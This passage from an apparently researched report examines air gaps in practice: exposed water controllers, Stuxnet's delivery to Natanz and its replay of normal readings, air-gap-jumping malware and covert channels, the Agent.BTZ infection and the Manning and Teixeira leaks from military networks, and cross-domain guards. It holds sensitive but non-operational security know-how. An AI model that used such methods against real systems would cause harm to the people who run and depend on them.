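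On 30 July CISA urged owners to remove exposed controllers from the internet as soon as possible. Forescout counted 2,844 exposed Rockwell controllers in the United States on 3 August, about 100 fewer than Censys had found four days earlier, but the two companies scan differently, so the difference does not show that owners had begun to respond. In late November, Udinmwen (2026), in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix*, reported that hundreds of water controllers were still open to the internet. Contractors may have connected most of them without the utilities realising, in which case warnings sent to the utilities won't help much.

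CISA's alert allows remote access to continue through a VPN or gateway that checks who is connecting, rather than asking for an air gap. The FBI and EPA also suggested private networks run by the mobile carriers, which let a utility keep its modems but take them off the public internet. These arrangements keep the pump connected while preventing strangers from reaching it directly.

In SC Media's *Unspecified threat actors targeting US water systems, CISA warns*, Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos estimates that even this partial re-isolation can take days or weeks, because a utility has to find every exposed device, rebuild remote access, change the passwords and check every controller. He says many utilities lack the time or staff to do it all at once. A hurried job can also miss the modem, which often has its own login page on the internet. Thomas sells security, and his estimate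 covers only the labour. The federal notices of 30 July don't give the number of utilities that disconnected or what it cost them.

A utility that gave up remote access altogether would have to send people to its pumps more often and would learn of faults later. The attacks give a rough idea of the burden, since CISA reported that some utilities had to operate by hand for a sustained period. Planned disconnection should be easier, because a controller that its owner has unplugged from the internet can keep starting and stopping the pump by itself, and the operator still has the password.

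Two days before its alert, CISA and agencies in Australia, Britain and Canada had advised operators to prepare for a more drastic step: isolating their most important control systems from all other networks while keeping essential services running, by hand if necessary. This temporary, emergency air gap would work only if the utility knew about every modem it had to unplug.

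## Stuxnet: malware that reached an isolated enrichment plant

The control network at the Natanz enrichment plant in central Iran was about as isolated from the internet as such a network can be. The plant's centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the lighter form of uranium, which sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Slightly enriched uranium fuels reactors, but highly enriched uranium can make a bomb, so the plant's owners had to expect attention from foreign intelligence services. From about 2007 to 2010, the malware now known as Stuxnet sabotaged centrifuges there. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has openly admitted responsibility.

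Outsiders have had to infer that the plant was isolated. *Stuxnet software worm hit 5 industrial facilities in Iran*, a Honolulu Star-Advertiser article on research by the security company Symantec, says a classified site like Natanz likely had no direct internet connection. The malware's design supports this. According to the February 2011 edition of Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, the program carried everything it needed for the sabotage, which makes most sense if its makers didn't expect to reach it once it was inside.

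An isolated plant still needs spare parts, visiting technicians and changes to its control logic. Engineers wrote the logic for Siemens controllers in a program called Step 7 on an ordinary Windows computer, then plugged that computer into the controller. Symantec notes that most of these computers had no network connection, so files had to reach them on removable media.

### Who brought in the first version

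According to *Stuxnet's Secret Twin* (Langner, 2013), an early version of the malware was already in Iranian control systems in 2007. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant has published two accounts of how that version got there.

In the first, the Dutch intelligence service AIVD recruited an Iranian engineer who visited Natanz several times as a technician. He collected information about the computers that controlled the centrifuges, which the Americans and Israelis used to adapt their program. Around September 2007 he brought the program in on a USB stick. NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019) reports that four intelligence sources confirmed the Dutch contribution, and that one of them called it the most important route into the plant.

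On 8 January 2024, after a two-year investigation, the newspaper instead named a Dutch engineer, Erik van Sabben. Its reporters had spoken to dozens of people, including 19 who worked for the Dutch intelligence services, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024). Van Sabben worked in Dubai, did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. The AIVD recruited him in 2005, and in 2007 he reportedly released the program at Natanz, probably by installing a water pump that contained it. NL Times says it is unclear whether he knew his role. He died in a motorcycle crash. DutchNews.nl says this happened two years later, but SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian Nuclear Facility* says it was two weeks after the attack.

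Several parts of the new account are in dispute. Ralph Langner, a control-systems specialist who had analyzed the malware, told SecurityWeek that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". His objection is strong if the pump was only a motor and a housing, but weaker if it had its own control computer. Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time, would not confirm the method because it was still classified. SecurityWeek adds that the attackers may have used the pump, the USB stick or both.

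The Dutch have also argued about who knew of van Sabben's role. The newspaper reported that the AIVD had told neither the government nor the parliamentary committee that oversees the agency. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* argues that it is implausible that the Dutch services acted independently. According to the Dutch House of Representatives (2025), the committee held an extra meeting with two ministers on 18 January 2024 and then saw no reason to ask further questions. When asked in writing whether the Dutch services had used Stuxnet again, the minister only referred to an earlier answer, according to the Dutch House of Representatives.

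In both accounts, someone with an ordinary reason to visit the plant brought the program past the air gap. No public documents support either account, so the person's identity and the object he carried remain uncertain.

### The suppliers that the attackers infected in 2009 and 2010

The evidence for the later versions is much better because each time the program infected a computer, it added that computer's name and the time to a list stored inside itself. Anyone who obtained a copy could therefore trace its route back to the first machine.

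Symantec collected 3,280 copies of Stuxnet and traced about 12,000 infections to ten starting points in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The attackers infected one organisation three times, another twice and the other three once each. In one of those last three, they infected three computers on the same day, which brings the total to ten starting points. The first of these initial infections was on 23 June 2009 and the last on 13 May 2010.

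Symantec did not name the organisations. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) used more than 2,000 copies to identify them, with varying confidence:

| First infected | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| June 2009 and April 2010 | Foolad Technic | Automation for steel and power plants |
| June 2009, March 2010 and May 2010 | Behpajooh | Industrial automation |
| July 2009 | Neda Industrial Group | Industrial automation; under American sanctions |
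| July 2009 | Control-Gostar Jahed ("practically confident") | Industrial automation |
| May 2010 | Kalaye Electric (the most probable of two candidates) | Made the IR-1, the centrifuge model at Natanz |

Staff and files from companies like these might plausibly end up at an enrichment plant. The companies had ordinary offices with internet connections, so the attackers could reach them far more easily than Natanz.

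The attackers seem to have infected their targets in more than one way. The first infection at Foolad Technic came only 12 hours after the programmers compiled that version of Stuxnet, which Kaspersky considered too soon for a USB drive to have carried it there. Symantec concluded that somebody had put the same infected USB drive into three computers at the probable centrifuge maker.

The records do not show how the program finally got into Natanz. Symantec thought a contractor or an insider might have carried it in, willingly or not, but called this speculation. Some of the suppliers may have been targets themselves, because the program also collected information from Step 7 files, and companies that automate factories have many of those. According to the records Kaspersky had, the infection at Neda never left the company.

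If van Sabben or the Iranian engineer had already got a program into the plant in 2007, it is unclear why the attackers needed suppliers two years later. Perhaps they wanted to deliver newer versions and no longer had anyone who could carry them in.

### What the program did at the plant

The 2009 and 2010 versions copied themselves between Windows computers over local networks and on USB drives. They used four flaws in Windows that Microsoft hadn't yet patched. The program checked each computer for Step 7. If it found Step 7, it examined the attached controllers and compared the equipment with a description of its target. It used computers that didn't match only to spread further. Siemens reported no damage to its customers' plants.

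The attackers could send commands to infected computers that were online, but they couldn't count on doing so at the plant. They therefore had to decide in advance what the program would look for, what it would change and how it would hide the changes. They left one way to correct it later, which was that older copies updated themselves from newer ones on the same local network. A new copy brought in by any route could then replace the others.

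When the program found its target, it changed the controllers' logic. The early version manipulated the valves. Kim Zetter's book *Countdown to Zero Day* describes how this raised the pressure inside the centrifuges, damaging them and disrupting the enrichment. At that point in her account, the sabotage had been going on for about a year. Later versions instead used the motors to change how fast the centrifuges spun.

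Meanwhile the operators saw normal readings, because Stuxnet recorded values from ordinary operation and played them back to the control room. If engineers had suspected the controllers and checked their logic in Step 7, Stuxnet would have shown them the original version. The plant's staff were relying on the compromised equipment to detect the compromise, and a gauge wired separately from the controllers might have been more reliable.

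If Byres was right about overconfidence, the air gap may have made the staff at Natanz slower to suspect sabotage. There is no published record of what they thought, but centrifuges of this type often broke down anyway, so the staff had an innocent explanation for the failures.

### How it spread to computers around the world

A Belarusian antivirus company discovered Stuxnet in June 2010. In July, Symantec began to monitor traffic between infected computers and the attackers' servers. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected machines, about 60% of them in Iran. The infected machines used more than 40,000 internet addresses in over 155 countries.

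The count includes only computers that could connect to the servers, so it leaves out fully isolated ones, including those the attackers most wanted to reach. From 22 August, the servers also stopped recording new infections in Iran, probably because Iran had blocked the connections. The true total was therefore higher, and Iran's share of it may have been too. Kaspersky later put the number of infected computers in the hundreds of thousands but did not explain how it got that figure.

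Infection records suggest that Stuxnet's wider spread began at Behpajooh, the automation company, and not, as a popular story has it, when an engineer took an infected laptop home from Natanz and connected it to the internet. The March 2010 version, which caused 69% of the infections that Symantec traced, started at Behpajooh. According to Kaspersky, it had moved from there to another network by 24 April, most likely that of Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker, which had thousands of computers and dealt with dozens of other companies. By July, this branch had reached companies in Russia and Belarus.

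So most of the known spread was between businesses and did not need to pass through the enrichment plant. The records don't rule out an escape from Natanz as well, because the 12,000 traced infections are only about an eighth of Symantec's count.

### How many centrifuges it destroyed

Stuxnet put about 1,000 centrifuges out of service, by the usual estimate. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of conflict in cyberspace, puts the loss at nearly 1,000 of the 9,000 IR-1 machines at Natanz, or about 11%. Other accounts put it at almost a fifth. Only some of the installed machines were enriching uranium at any time, and the higher figure may be a share of those. If 5,000 were running, 1,000 would be a fifth.

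Iran admitted that its enemies had used software in electronic parts to cause problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges. *A Fierce Domain* notes that it was unusual for Iran to admit even that much. The statement is also the best public evidence that Stuxnet reached the plant, because a government has little to gain from inventing a successful attack on its own facility.

The number of centrifuges Stuxnet destroyed is much less certain. The public evidence comes largely from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors counted centrifuges on their visits to Natanz. Their counts can show that machines were gone, but the inspectors did not report why, and the IR-1 centrifuge was unreliable even without sabotage. The counts would also miss any broken machines that operators replaced between visits.

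Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and concluded that the 2009 version of Stuxnet was neither very effective nor well timed. She thought the attack might even have benefited Iran overall. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), she argued that the attack revealed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and that Iran had more centrifuges and enriched uranium to higher levels after the discovery than before.

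Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, was more cautious. The Cato Institute quotes his judgement that Stuxnet produced at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". The institute adds that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold, from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013.

The growing stockpile shows that the attack did not stop enrichment, but the stockpile might have grown faster without the attack. By a rough calculation, Iran would have lost about six weeks' production if it lost a ninth of its centrifuges and took a whole year to replace them, or about ten weeks' production if it lost a fifth of its working machines for a year. Either figure is compatible with Lindsay's temporary slow-down.

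Both are far below the delay of several years that DutchNews.nl reported in 2024. A delay that long would require large indirect losses, for example from months of searching for faults or from engineers no longer trusting their equipment. The early version might also have reduced output for a long time without breaking many machines. Barzashka's conclusions about timing and effectiveness concern the 2009 version, not the early one. Such losses are possible, but nobody has publicly measured them.

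Her argument that the attack was a net benefit to Iran is the weakest part of the sceptical case. Iran may well have improved its security after Stuxnet was discovered, but it was already expanding the plant, so the later growth doesn't show that the attack helped.

### What the air gap cost the attackers

Stuxnet shows that an air gap can fail even at a site with strong reasons to maintain it. The plant needed files, parts and people from outside to keep running, and on every plausible account Stuxnet arrived with one of them. The operators could not have closed that route completely without stopping maintenance.

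It doesn't follow that the air gap was useless. In Ukraine, the attackers could log in and open the breakers themselves. At Natanz the attackers had to do much more, although not all of it was because of the air gap:

| What the attackers needed | Basis | Would they have needed it for a connected plant? |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the controllers, and a replica to test on | Symantec's inference | Yes, to damage centrifuges without giving themselves away |
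| Five to ten core developers for about six months | Symantec's estimate | Yes, but probably fewer |
| Four unpatched Windows flaws and two stolen certificates, which made the software look legitimate | The program's code | Perhaps some of them |
| A person with access to the plant | De Volkskrant's reporting | Probably not |
| Ten infections at suppliers over almost 11 months | The infection records | Probably not |

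Symantec's estimate comes to two and a half to five years of work for one person, not counting testers and managers. Much of that went into getting the program to its target. Of the 13 main features in Symantec's summary, six are ways of copying the program to other machines, and a seventh lets copies update one another. An intruder with a live connection could have done most of this by hand. If those seven features took half the programming time, the air gap added one to three years of work for one person.

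Programming was probably a small part of Stuxnet's cost. Even at $500,000 a year per developer, five developer-years of work would cost $2.5 million. Hayden reportedly told one of de Volkskrant's sources that Stuxnet had cost between $1 billion and $2 billion, though the prominent malware researchers Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen told SecurityWeek they doubted that figure. If it is even roughly right, almost all of the money went on other things, such as spies, test centrifuges and earlier work on the plant.

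The air gap also slowed the attackers. If the Dutch account is correct, about two years passed between van Sabben's recruitment and the delivery. In 2009 and 2010, a new version took an average of 19 days after it was compiled to first infect a supplier, and it still had to get from there to the plant. An intruder with a live connection can try a change, see what happens and correct it the same day.

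The air gap probably contributed to the attackers' exposure. Symantec thought the attackers may have needed a self-copying program to reach an isolated computer whose location they didn't know. The copying also spread the program to tens of thousands of computers unrelated to enrichment, where antivirus companies could find it. By then the attackers had probably done most of what they wanted, but they lost a very expensive tool.

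The money and effort required for such an attack would deter the likely enemies of an owner who mainly faces criminals or activists, but they did not deter two governments that considered the plant a threat worth years of work. Natanz was an unusually valuable target, so the case is weak evidence of how often anyone would go to such trouble elsewhere.

### Other malware built to cross air gaps

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) reviewed every known set of malicious tools designed to work across an air gap. It found 17, going back about 15 years, four of which became known in the first half of 2020. The 17 include Agent.BTZ, the malware associated with the 2008 infection of United States military networks. SecurityWeek reports that another, USBStealer, dates back to 2005, so Stuxnet was not the first.

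All 17 attacked Windows, used USB drives to carry data across the gap, and did some spying. Stuxnet copied engineering files as well as sabotaging machinery. More than three-quarters of the 17 relied on malicious shortcuts or on files that Windows opens automatically when someone inserts a drive.

ESET distinguished two ways attackers reach an isolated network. Usually they first infect a connected computer, for example by email, and wait for someone to plug in a USB drive. The malware copies itself to the drive, an employee carries the drive to the isolated network, and stolen files travel back the same way. In rarer cases, the attack involves no connected computer, and an agent or a collaborator on the site has to handle the drive. The 2019 account of Stuxnet, which involves an Iranian engineer and a USB stick, describes an attack of the second type.

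The attackers had limited control even after their tools crossed an air gap. About half of the tools could only send information out, so the attackers could not give them new commands or correct mistakes once they were inside. Most of the others could carry out only a few commands, such as stealing files that matched a pattern.

ESET attributed all 17 to advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for skilled groups that work for long periods against chosen targets, usually with government backing. It has since found more. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that a group named GoldenJackal stole information from isolated systems of European governments on at least three occasions, again using USB drives. In TechFinitive's *GoldenJackal attacks prove that air-gapped security still isn't enough*, an ESET researcher said that breaking into an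 isolated network takes far more resources than breaking into a connected one, and that only advanced persistent threats had built tools for it so far.

The 17 are sets of tools rather than breaches, and one set can have many victims. The true number of sets is certainly higher, because antivirus companies discover new malware largely through reports that their products send over the internet, and an isolated computer sends none. Several of the tools were in use for years before anyone noticed them. Three of the 17 sets are known only from leaked documents, and ESET has never found copies of them.

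A blind spot of this kind should hide careful attackers better than careless ones, so ESET's sample may make the typical attack look cruder than it is. Still, 17 out of 17 is striking for tools that different groups developed over 15 years. ESET recommends removing or disabling USB ports where possible and cleaning drives before anyone inserts them. Those measures would have obstructed every tool in the review. They might not have stopped an infected water pump, if one was used, and a plant without USB ports still needs another way to bring in updates.

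Much of the research on crossing air gaps concerns more exotic methods. Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have made isolated computers leak data through radio, heat, fan noise and the blinking light of a hard drive, which a drone's camera read through a window. They have also extracted data from a computer inside a metal enclosure designed to block radio signals, according to Schneier (2018), in *Jumping Air Gaps*.

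ESET found no confirmed use of any such method in a real attack. There have been alleged sightings, but nobody has published an analysis that other researchers could check. The blind spot applies here too, and a signal made of sound or heat leaves less evidence than a file on a USB drive. But attackers also have little reason to use these methods, because most need a receiver close by, and an attacker who has already got malware into the building on a USB drive can usually get the data out the same way.

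## United States military networks: infection, a ban on USB drives, and leaks

Agent.BTZ, one of the 17 sets of tools in ESET's review, got into the classified networks of the United States military in 2008. The military banned USB drives and partly lifted the ban 15 months later. In early 2010 an Army analyst took hundreds of thousands of secret documents out on discs. Yet the military's secret network is still separate from the internet about 30 years after it was built, while few power companies or factories have kept their control networks separate.

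### SIPRNet and JWICS

The Department of Defense runs separate networks for different levels of secrecy. NIPRNet carries unclassified work and connects to the internet. The Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, or SIPRNet, carries secret material such as battle plans and intelligence reports. The Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, or JWICS, carries top-secret intelligence.

In 2011, Teresa Takai, the Defense Department's chief information officer, and Thomas Ferguson, a senior intelligence official there, described SIPRNet to a Senate committee as something like a classified internet (Takai and Ferguson, 2011, *Joint Statement for the Record*). It has web pages and search engines, and a search can turn up documents from any connected agency that gives the user access. The department created the network in the mid-1990s. By 2011 it linked about 2,000 military locations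 and had 400,000 to 500,000 department users, all with at least a secret clearance.

They said every connection is "physically protected and cryptographically isolated". The computers sit in guarded buildings, where equipment encrypts the traffic before it leaves so that it can travel between bases over lines that also carry other traffic. The separation therefore depends partly on encryption.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, investigators found that agencies had held pieces of information about the plotters and failed to share them. The government then connected more of its databases and let more people search them. As a result, an Army analyst in Iraq could read reports from American embassies all over the world. These changes didn't connect SIPRNet to the internet, but they gave it far more users and documents. Takai and Ferguson acknowledged that easier access had made the data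 more vulnerable, because a single authorised user could now copy enormous amounts of it from several agencies.

### The infection of 2008

Agent.BTZ was a worm (a self-copying program) that spread on USB drives and could start automatically when someone inserted one. It could also search for documents, open a back door and contact a remote server for instructions.

Nakashima's Washington Post article *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (2011) reconstructed the worm's discovery from interviews with two dozen officials and others who knew about the operation. In October 2008, a young analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects classified networks and spies on foreign ones, noticed signals from a program attempting to contact its makers. The agency found the worm on both SIPRNet and JWICS.

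The worm kept sending out requests for instructions, so the analysts wrote a program that recognised these signals and replied with a command to shut down. On 25 October they drove a server to a nearby office of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the military's long-distance networks, and tested the program there. The copy of the worm on the test server stopped sending signals. But technicians still had to take infected computers offline one at a time, clean them and reformat their hard drives. New infections did not tail off until early 2009. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reports that the whole clean-up took nearly 14 months of stop-and-go work.

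The military did not know its own networks well. General Kevin Chilton, who headed US Strategic Command, told a conference that he had asked how many computers were on the network and how technicians had set them up, and "couldn't get an answer in over a month". Small waterworks had a similar problem, with modems missing from their records.

Accounts differ on how the worm got in. *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010), the official version by then deputy defense secretary William Lynn, says that a foreign intelligence agency put the code on a flash drive, which somebody inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. According to *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*, a report on a talk he gave after the article, the person had been moving data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Nakashima's sources thought it more likely that someone in Afghanistan,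 where the most infections occurred, had used a drive at an internet café and then in a classified computer. In both versions, an authorized user brought the worm in. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the first one, so Lynn's account seems more definite than their search would allow.

It isn't certain that anyone aimed the worm at the military. Agent.BTZ was a variant of a three-year-old worm that Symantec had put in its lowest risk category, and several people who worked on the clean-up told Shachtman they doubted a government was behind it. Lynn answered that it was "tied to a foreign intelligence service" but would not explain how he knew. In December 2016 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security listed Agent.BTZ among the tools of Russian intelligence, which supports Lynn's claim, but they published no evidence specific to the worm.

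The makers of Stuxnet spent years on a program for one plant, but a modified version of a common worm was enough to reach both of the military's main classified networks. The difference may lie in how many people could carry malware in. Natanz had a limited staff and a few regular suppliers, while SIPRNet had hundreds of thousands of users, some of whom were in war zones and moved files by hand every day.

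Officials told Nakashima they had found no evidence that the worm reached a master computer or delivered secret documents to an enemy. Shachtman gave a likely reason: both classified networks had "only the thinnest of connections" to the public internet. Without a connection, the worm's makers could not have used its back door or even known that it had arrived. The isolation seems to have failed to keep the worm out but made it much less useful once it was in.

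But stolen files could also have left on USB drives, and the military could not inspect every drive that had passed between its networks. One officer told Shachtman in 2010 that it was unclear how much information the worm had taken and whether any of it had got out.

### The ban on USB drives

In November 2008 Strategic Command banned USB drives, memory cards and similar devices throughout the department. The ban only partly re-isolated the networks, because it stopped people from carrying files by hand on these devices but left the cable connections unchanged. Nakashima calls the ban the most controversial order of the operation. Officers in the field had relied on the drives to download combat imagery and share reports after a mission. Early on, a four-star general asked when the danger would pass and the extra security could end. Richard George, a technical director at the NSA, recalled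 having to tell him "that this is never going to be over".

The ban lasted in full until 12 February 2010, when Strategic Command allowed limited use again. The new order covered computers on all three networks, including the top-secret one, according to Inside Defense. Garamone (2010), in *Military eases thumb drive, flash media bans*, sets out the conditions:

- Only operations that depended on the drives could use them, and an approval authority had to agree.
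- The government had to buy, own and keep an inventory of every drive. Personal drives remained forbidden.
- Official drives could not go into outside computers without permission.
- Users had to scan the drives, and the department would audit randomly chosen people and devices.

The military first relaxed the ban for units in Afghanistan and Iraq because they needed the drives most urgently. The worm had spread especially widely in those two countries, and the units received kits of scanning equipment.

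The Army kept its own ban until it had met conditions such as properly configured networks. Hoggatt reported in *Thumb drives, flash media still prohibited on Air Force Network* that the Air Force kept its ban until it had written its own procedures. Vice Admiral Carl Mauney, deputy head of Strategic Command, expected some commanders to decline the drives altogether because their staff had learned to manage without them.

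That counts against a simple version of the claim that usefulness wears down isolation. A ban that lasts long enough can reduce the demand for what it forbids. But the staff who managed without USB drives were still moving files, and some were probably writing them to discs.

### Manning's discs

Chelsea Manning, then known as Bradley, was an Army intelligence analyst at a base near Baghdad. In January 2010, while the ban on USB drives was still fully in force, she copied military reports on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan from SIPRNet to a rewritable disc. That spring she also copied State Department cables. She moved the files to her own laptop, which had an internet connection, and sent them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents.

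WikiLeaks released thousands of documents on Afghanistan in July 2010, about 400,000 reports from Iraq in October and the first of about 250,000 cables in November. One CD holds about 700 megabytes, enough for hundreds of thousands of pages of plain text. The military discovered the leak because Manning, an analyst, described it in an online chat to a man who reported her, not because anyone noticed her copying several databases. A court martial convicted her in 2013.

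Manning had a clearance, an account and a job that involved searching SIPRNet, so she did not have to break in. She broke the rules by taking the files away, but the computer did not block her from copying them. In August 2010 the Secretary of Defense ordered two internal studies, which found that units in war zones relied too heavily on removable media and that the department had little ability to spot unusual behaviour on its classified networks.

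### The computers that could still write

The quickest remedy was to stop classified computers from writing to removable media. On most, the department used security software that could block the devices and report to a central office. On others, technicians removed the disc-writing software or took out the drives. By March 2011, the department had removed the ability to write to removable media from all SIPRNet computers except what Takai and Ferguson called "the few – currently about 12%" that kept it "for operational reasons".

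Soldiers had to move data to places that SIPRNet did not reach, including networks shared with allied countries and weapons platforms such as aircraft. The two internal studies had considered a complete block, but because of these transfers, the department judged the effect on operations acceptable only if a small number of computers stayed exempt.

The exception covered about one computer in eight, which is a lot. An article reproduced by Vulners, an online database of security news, puts the number of computers with access to SIPRNet at about 220,000. If that is right, about 26,000 could still write to removable media, an average of 13 at each of the network's locations. This was only eight months after the first WikiLeaks release, when pressure to close the route must have been at its highest.

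The exempt computers had safeguards. Some were in designated kiosks where two people had to be present, and the security software reported each write as it happened. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011), the software also reported every unauthorised attempt. Someone in Manning's position would have needed a colleague's help or would have left a record. The 12% therefore measures how much work still depended on carrying data out, but overstates how many computers a lone insider could have used in secret.

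The department did much less to reduce what people could read. Takai and Ferguson said it did not want to return to the separate compartments used before 2001, and that analysts and planners would still need "enormous amounts of data". Instead, it planned to issue smart cards to 500,000 SIPRNet users by the end of 2012 so that it could tell who had opened which files. The State Department went further and moved its database of cables from SIPRNet to the top-secret JWICS, which has fewer users, according to emptywheel's *One Year After Collateral Murder Release*.

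### The executive order and the Teixeira leak

On 7 October 2011, in response to the WikiLeaks releases, President Obama signed Executive Order 13587. It required every agency with a classified network to appoint a senior official responsible for protecting classified information and to set up a programme for detecting insider threats, meaning employees who might misuse their access. It also created a government-wide task force to set standards for those programmes. The order increased supervision of employees but left the agencies' networks connected to one another.

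By then the military had begun to monitor how people used SIPRNet. In answers published by the Federation of American Scientists (2012), Takai and Ferguson later told the Senate that US Cyber Command, which defends the military's networks, had a way of reporting certain unusual behaviour. They said that merely knowing about the monitoring would deter "willful mischief", but they offered no evidence of deterrence, and there could hardly have been much so soon.

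Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, looked after computer systems at an intelligence unit on Cape Cod and had a top-secret clearance. In 2022 and 2023, he read intelligence reports that had nothing to do with his job and shared them with friends on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. At first he typed out what he had read, but later he printed documents, took them home and posted photographs of them. The documents spread to other sites, and the FBI arrested him in April 2023. A federal court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024.

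Blocks on discs and USB drives could not stop Teixeira from printing classified documents, and his unit had no controls for monitoring what people printed. The human side of the insider programme also failed. The Air Force's inspector general found that supervisors had caught Teixeira taking notes on classified material in September 2022 and had told him to stop. In the following months, they again saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his job. People who knew of these incidents did not report all of them to security officials.

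The controls may have reduced the size of the leak. Reporters counted hundreds of documents leaked by Teixeira, whereas Manning copied about 650,000 Iraq reports and embassy cables. Printing, carrying and photographing that many documents would take much longer than copying them to a disc. But Teixeira wanted to impress a small group of friends and may never have wanted whole databases, so the comparison is only suggestive.

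### What an air gap can prevent

The infection was a breach from outside. Lynn later said that until then, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated". Manning and Teixeira were insiders who removed information they were authorised to access.

| Case | What crossed the boundary | Who carried it | What the isolation did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent.BTZ, 2008 | A program, going in | Probably a user who didn't know | Let it in, but probably kept its makers from controlling it |
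| Manning, 2010 | Databases, going out on disc | An analyst with a clearance | Made her carry the files out of the building |
| Teixeira, 2022–23 | Notes and printed pages, going out | A technician with a clearance | Made him carry paper or remember what he read |

An air gap defends against people attacking over a network, but an insider already has access to the computers behind it. At most, it forces the insider to carry out something physical, which a guard or colleague might notice. At Manning's base and in Teixeira's unit, nobody acted in time to prevent the leaks.

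Dealing with insiders requires other controls, such as limits on what each person can read, records of what they copy or print, and a second person in the room. A larger network makes this harder, even if its outer boundary is perfect. If one user in 100,000 were willing to leak secrets in a given year, a network with 500,000 users would have five potential leakers.

The 2011 remedy also did more to prevent leaks than infections. Stopping a computer from writing to discs makes it harder for an insider to copy data out, but a worm can still come in on a disc if the computer can read it.

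### Inspected crossing points

The military has always needed to move some data between its networks. For example, weather forecasts and software updates start out on unclassified systems, and allied pilots need parts of a secret plan. Staff can carry the data on discs or send it through a cross-domain solution, a system that inspects data passing between networks with different levels of secrecy. The guards that engineers began to build in the 1970s are one type of cross-domain solution.

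Suppose an officer on SIPRNet wants to send a list of closed roads to a relief organisation through the unclassified network. A typical guard handles the message in these steps:

1. The guard accepts the message on its classified side and ends the connection there, so the two networks never communicate directly.
2. It checks that the sender and the recipient are on its lists and that the message's security label permits release.
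3. It opens the file, confirms that the format is one it allows, and searches for forbidden words and known malware.
4. It verifies the digital signature, which can show that an authorised person has approved the release.
5. It strips out anything the recipient doesn't need, such as hidden data about the file's author.
6. It sends what remains from its unclassified side and records the transfer.

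Traffic in the other direction needs different checks because the main danger is incoming malware rather than leaked secrets. A firewall could do some of these checks, but engineers build a guard to keep working when part of it fails. They separate the small program that checks messages from the larger software that handles network traffic, so a fault there should not let a message skip inspection.

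By the official definition, a network connected to another through an automatic guard has no air gap from it. Nakashima describes the classified networks as typically "air-gapped", but Shachtman's phrase about thin connections is closer to how they work. They are separate from the internet in the sense that a stranger can't reach a SIPRNet computer by typing in its address. The military's unclassified network, an inspection and rules about what may pass stand between them and the internet.

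The government does not publish a count of these crossing points, so it is hard to say whether their number has grown. One policy may have reduced it. DISA's *About CDES* describes a service that runs shared crossing points for the whole department, so that each command does not have to build its own. Having fewer, shared crossing points makes them easier to watch, but each carries more traffic.

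In training slides, CSIAC (2024), a Defense Department information centre for cybersecurity, says that forces increasingly need to share information without exposing their most sensitive systems, citing a plan to link the command systems of all the armed services. The slides also cite a January 2022 presidential memorandum that gave a national office authority over cross-domain technology. DISA has also added buffer zones to SIPRNet, one for other federal agencies and one for data it can release to partners.

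New ways to move data between military networks are also appearing. In June 2025 DISA announced that it could use an Amazon product to transfer data between its unclassified and secret clouds, where programmers build software for the military. Mohseni (2025), in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*, says that such transfers had often meant burning CDs by hand. The new route is faster, and the agency says it improves both security and efficiency.

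Byres would have approved of the change. It plausibly improves security because a guard checks every file in the same way and people burn fewer discs that somebody could take home. But while a bad file on a disc is a single mistake, a flaw in a guard's rules lets the same kind of file through every time until someone finds it.

Classified networks have nevertheless kept their separation far better than control networks have, probably in part because their users have a separate network for unclassified work. An officer who wants to read the news or email a supplier can use a computer on NIPRNet, so there is little reason to connect SIPRNet directly to the internet. A factory that wanted live production figures had no such alternative, because the figures existed only on the control network. The military also requires formal approval for each new crossing point, while the companies that McGurk's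 teams visited had let their links accumulate. Running two or more networks side by side is expensive, but the military has paid for them since the 1990s. Agencies have recently begun to install language models on the classified networks instead of connecting those networks to the models' public versions.

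## Nuclear reactors: isolation required by regulation

Nuclear power plants are the main civilian exception to the erosion of air gaps, and even Byres thought reactor control systems might be truly isolated. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American plants, whose operators have kept outside networks away from the equipment that shuts down and cools the reactors. But the networks around that equipment were once much like a factory's, and in January 2003 a worm got into one at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

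### Davis-Besse

The worm, Slammer, attacked a Microsoft database program by sending a 376-byte packet to random internet addresses. Each infected server then did the same. The corporate firewall at FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, blocked the port that Slammer used. But a consultant who supplied software for one of the company's servers had a leased data line that joined the corporate network behind the firewall. Slammer infected a server at the consultant's firm and spread over that line to the corporate network, then to the plant's network.

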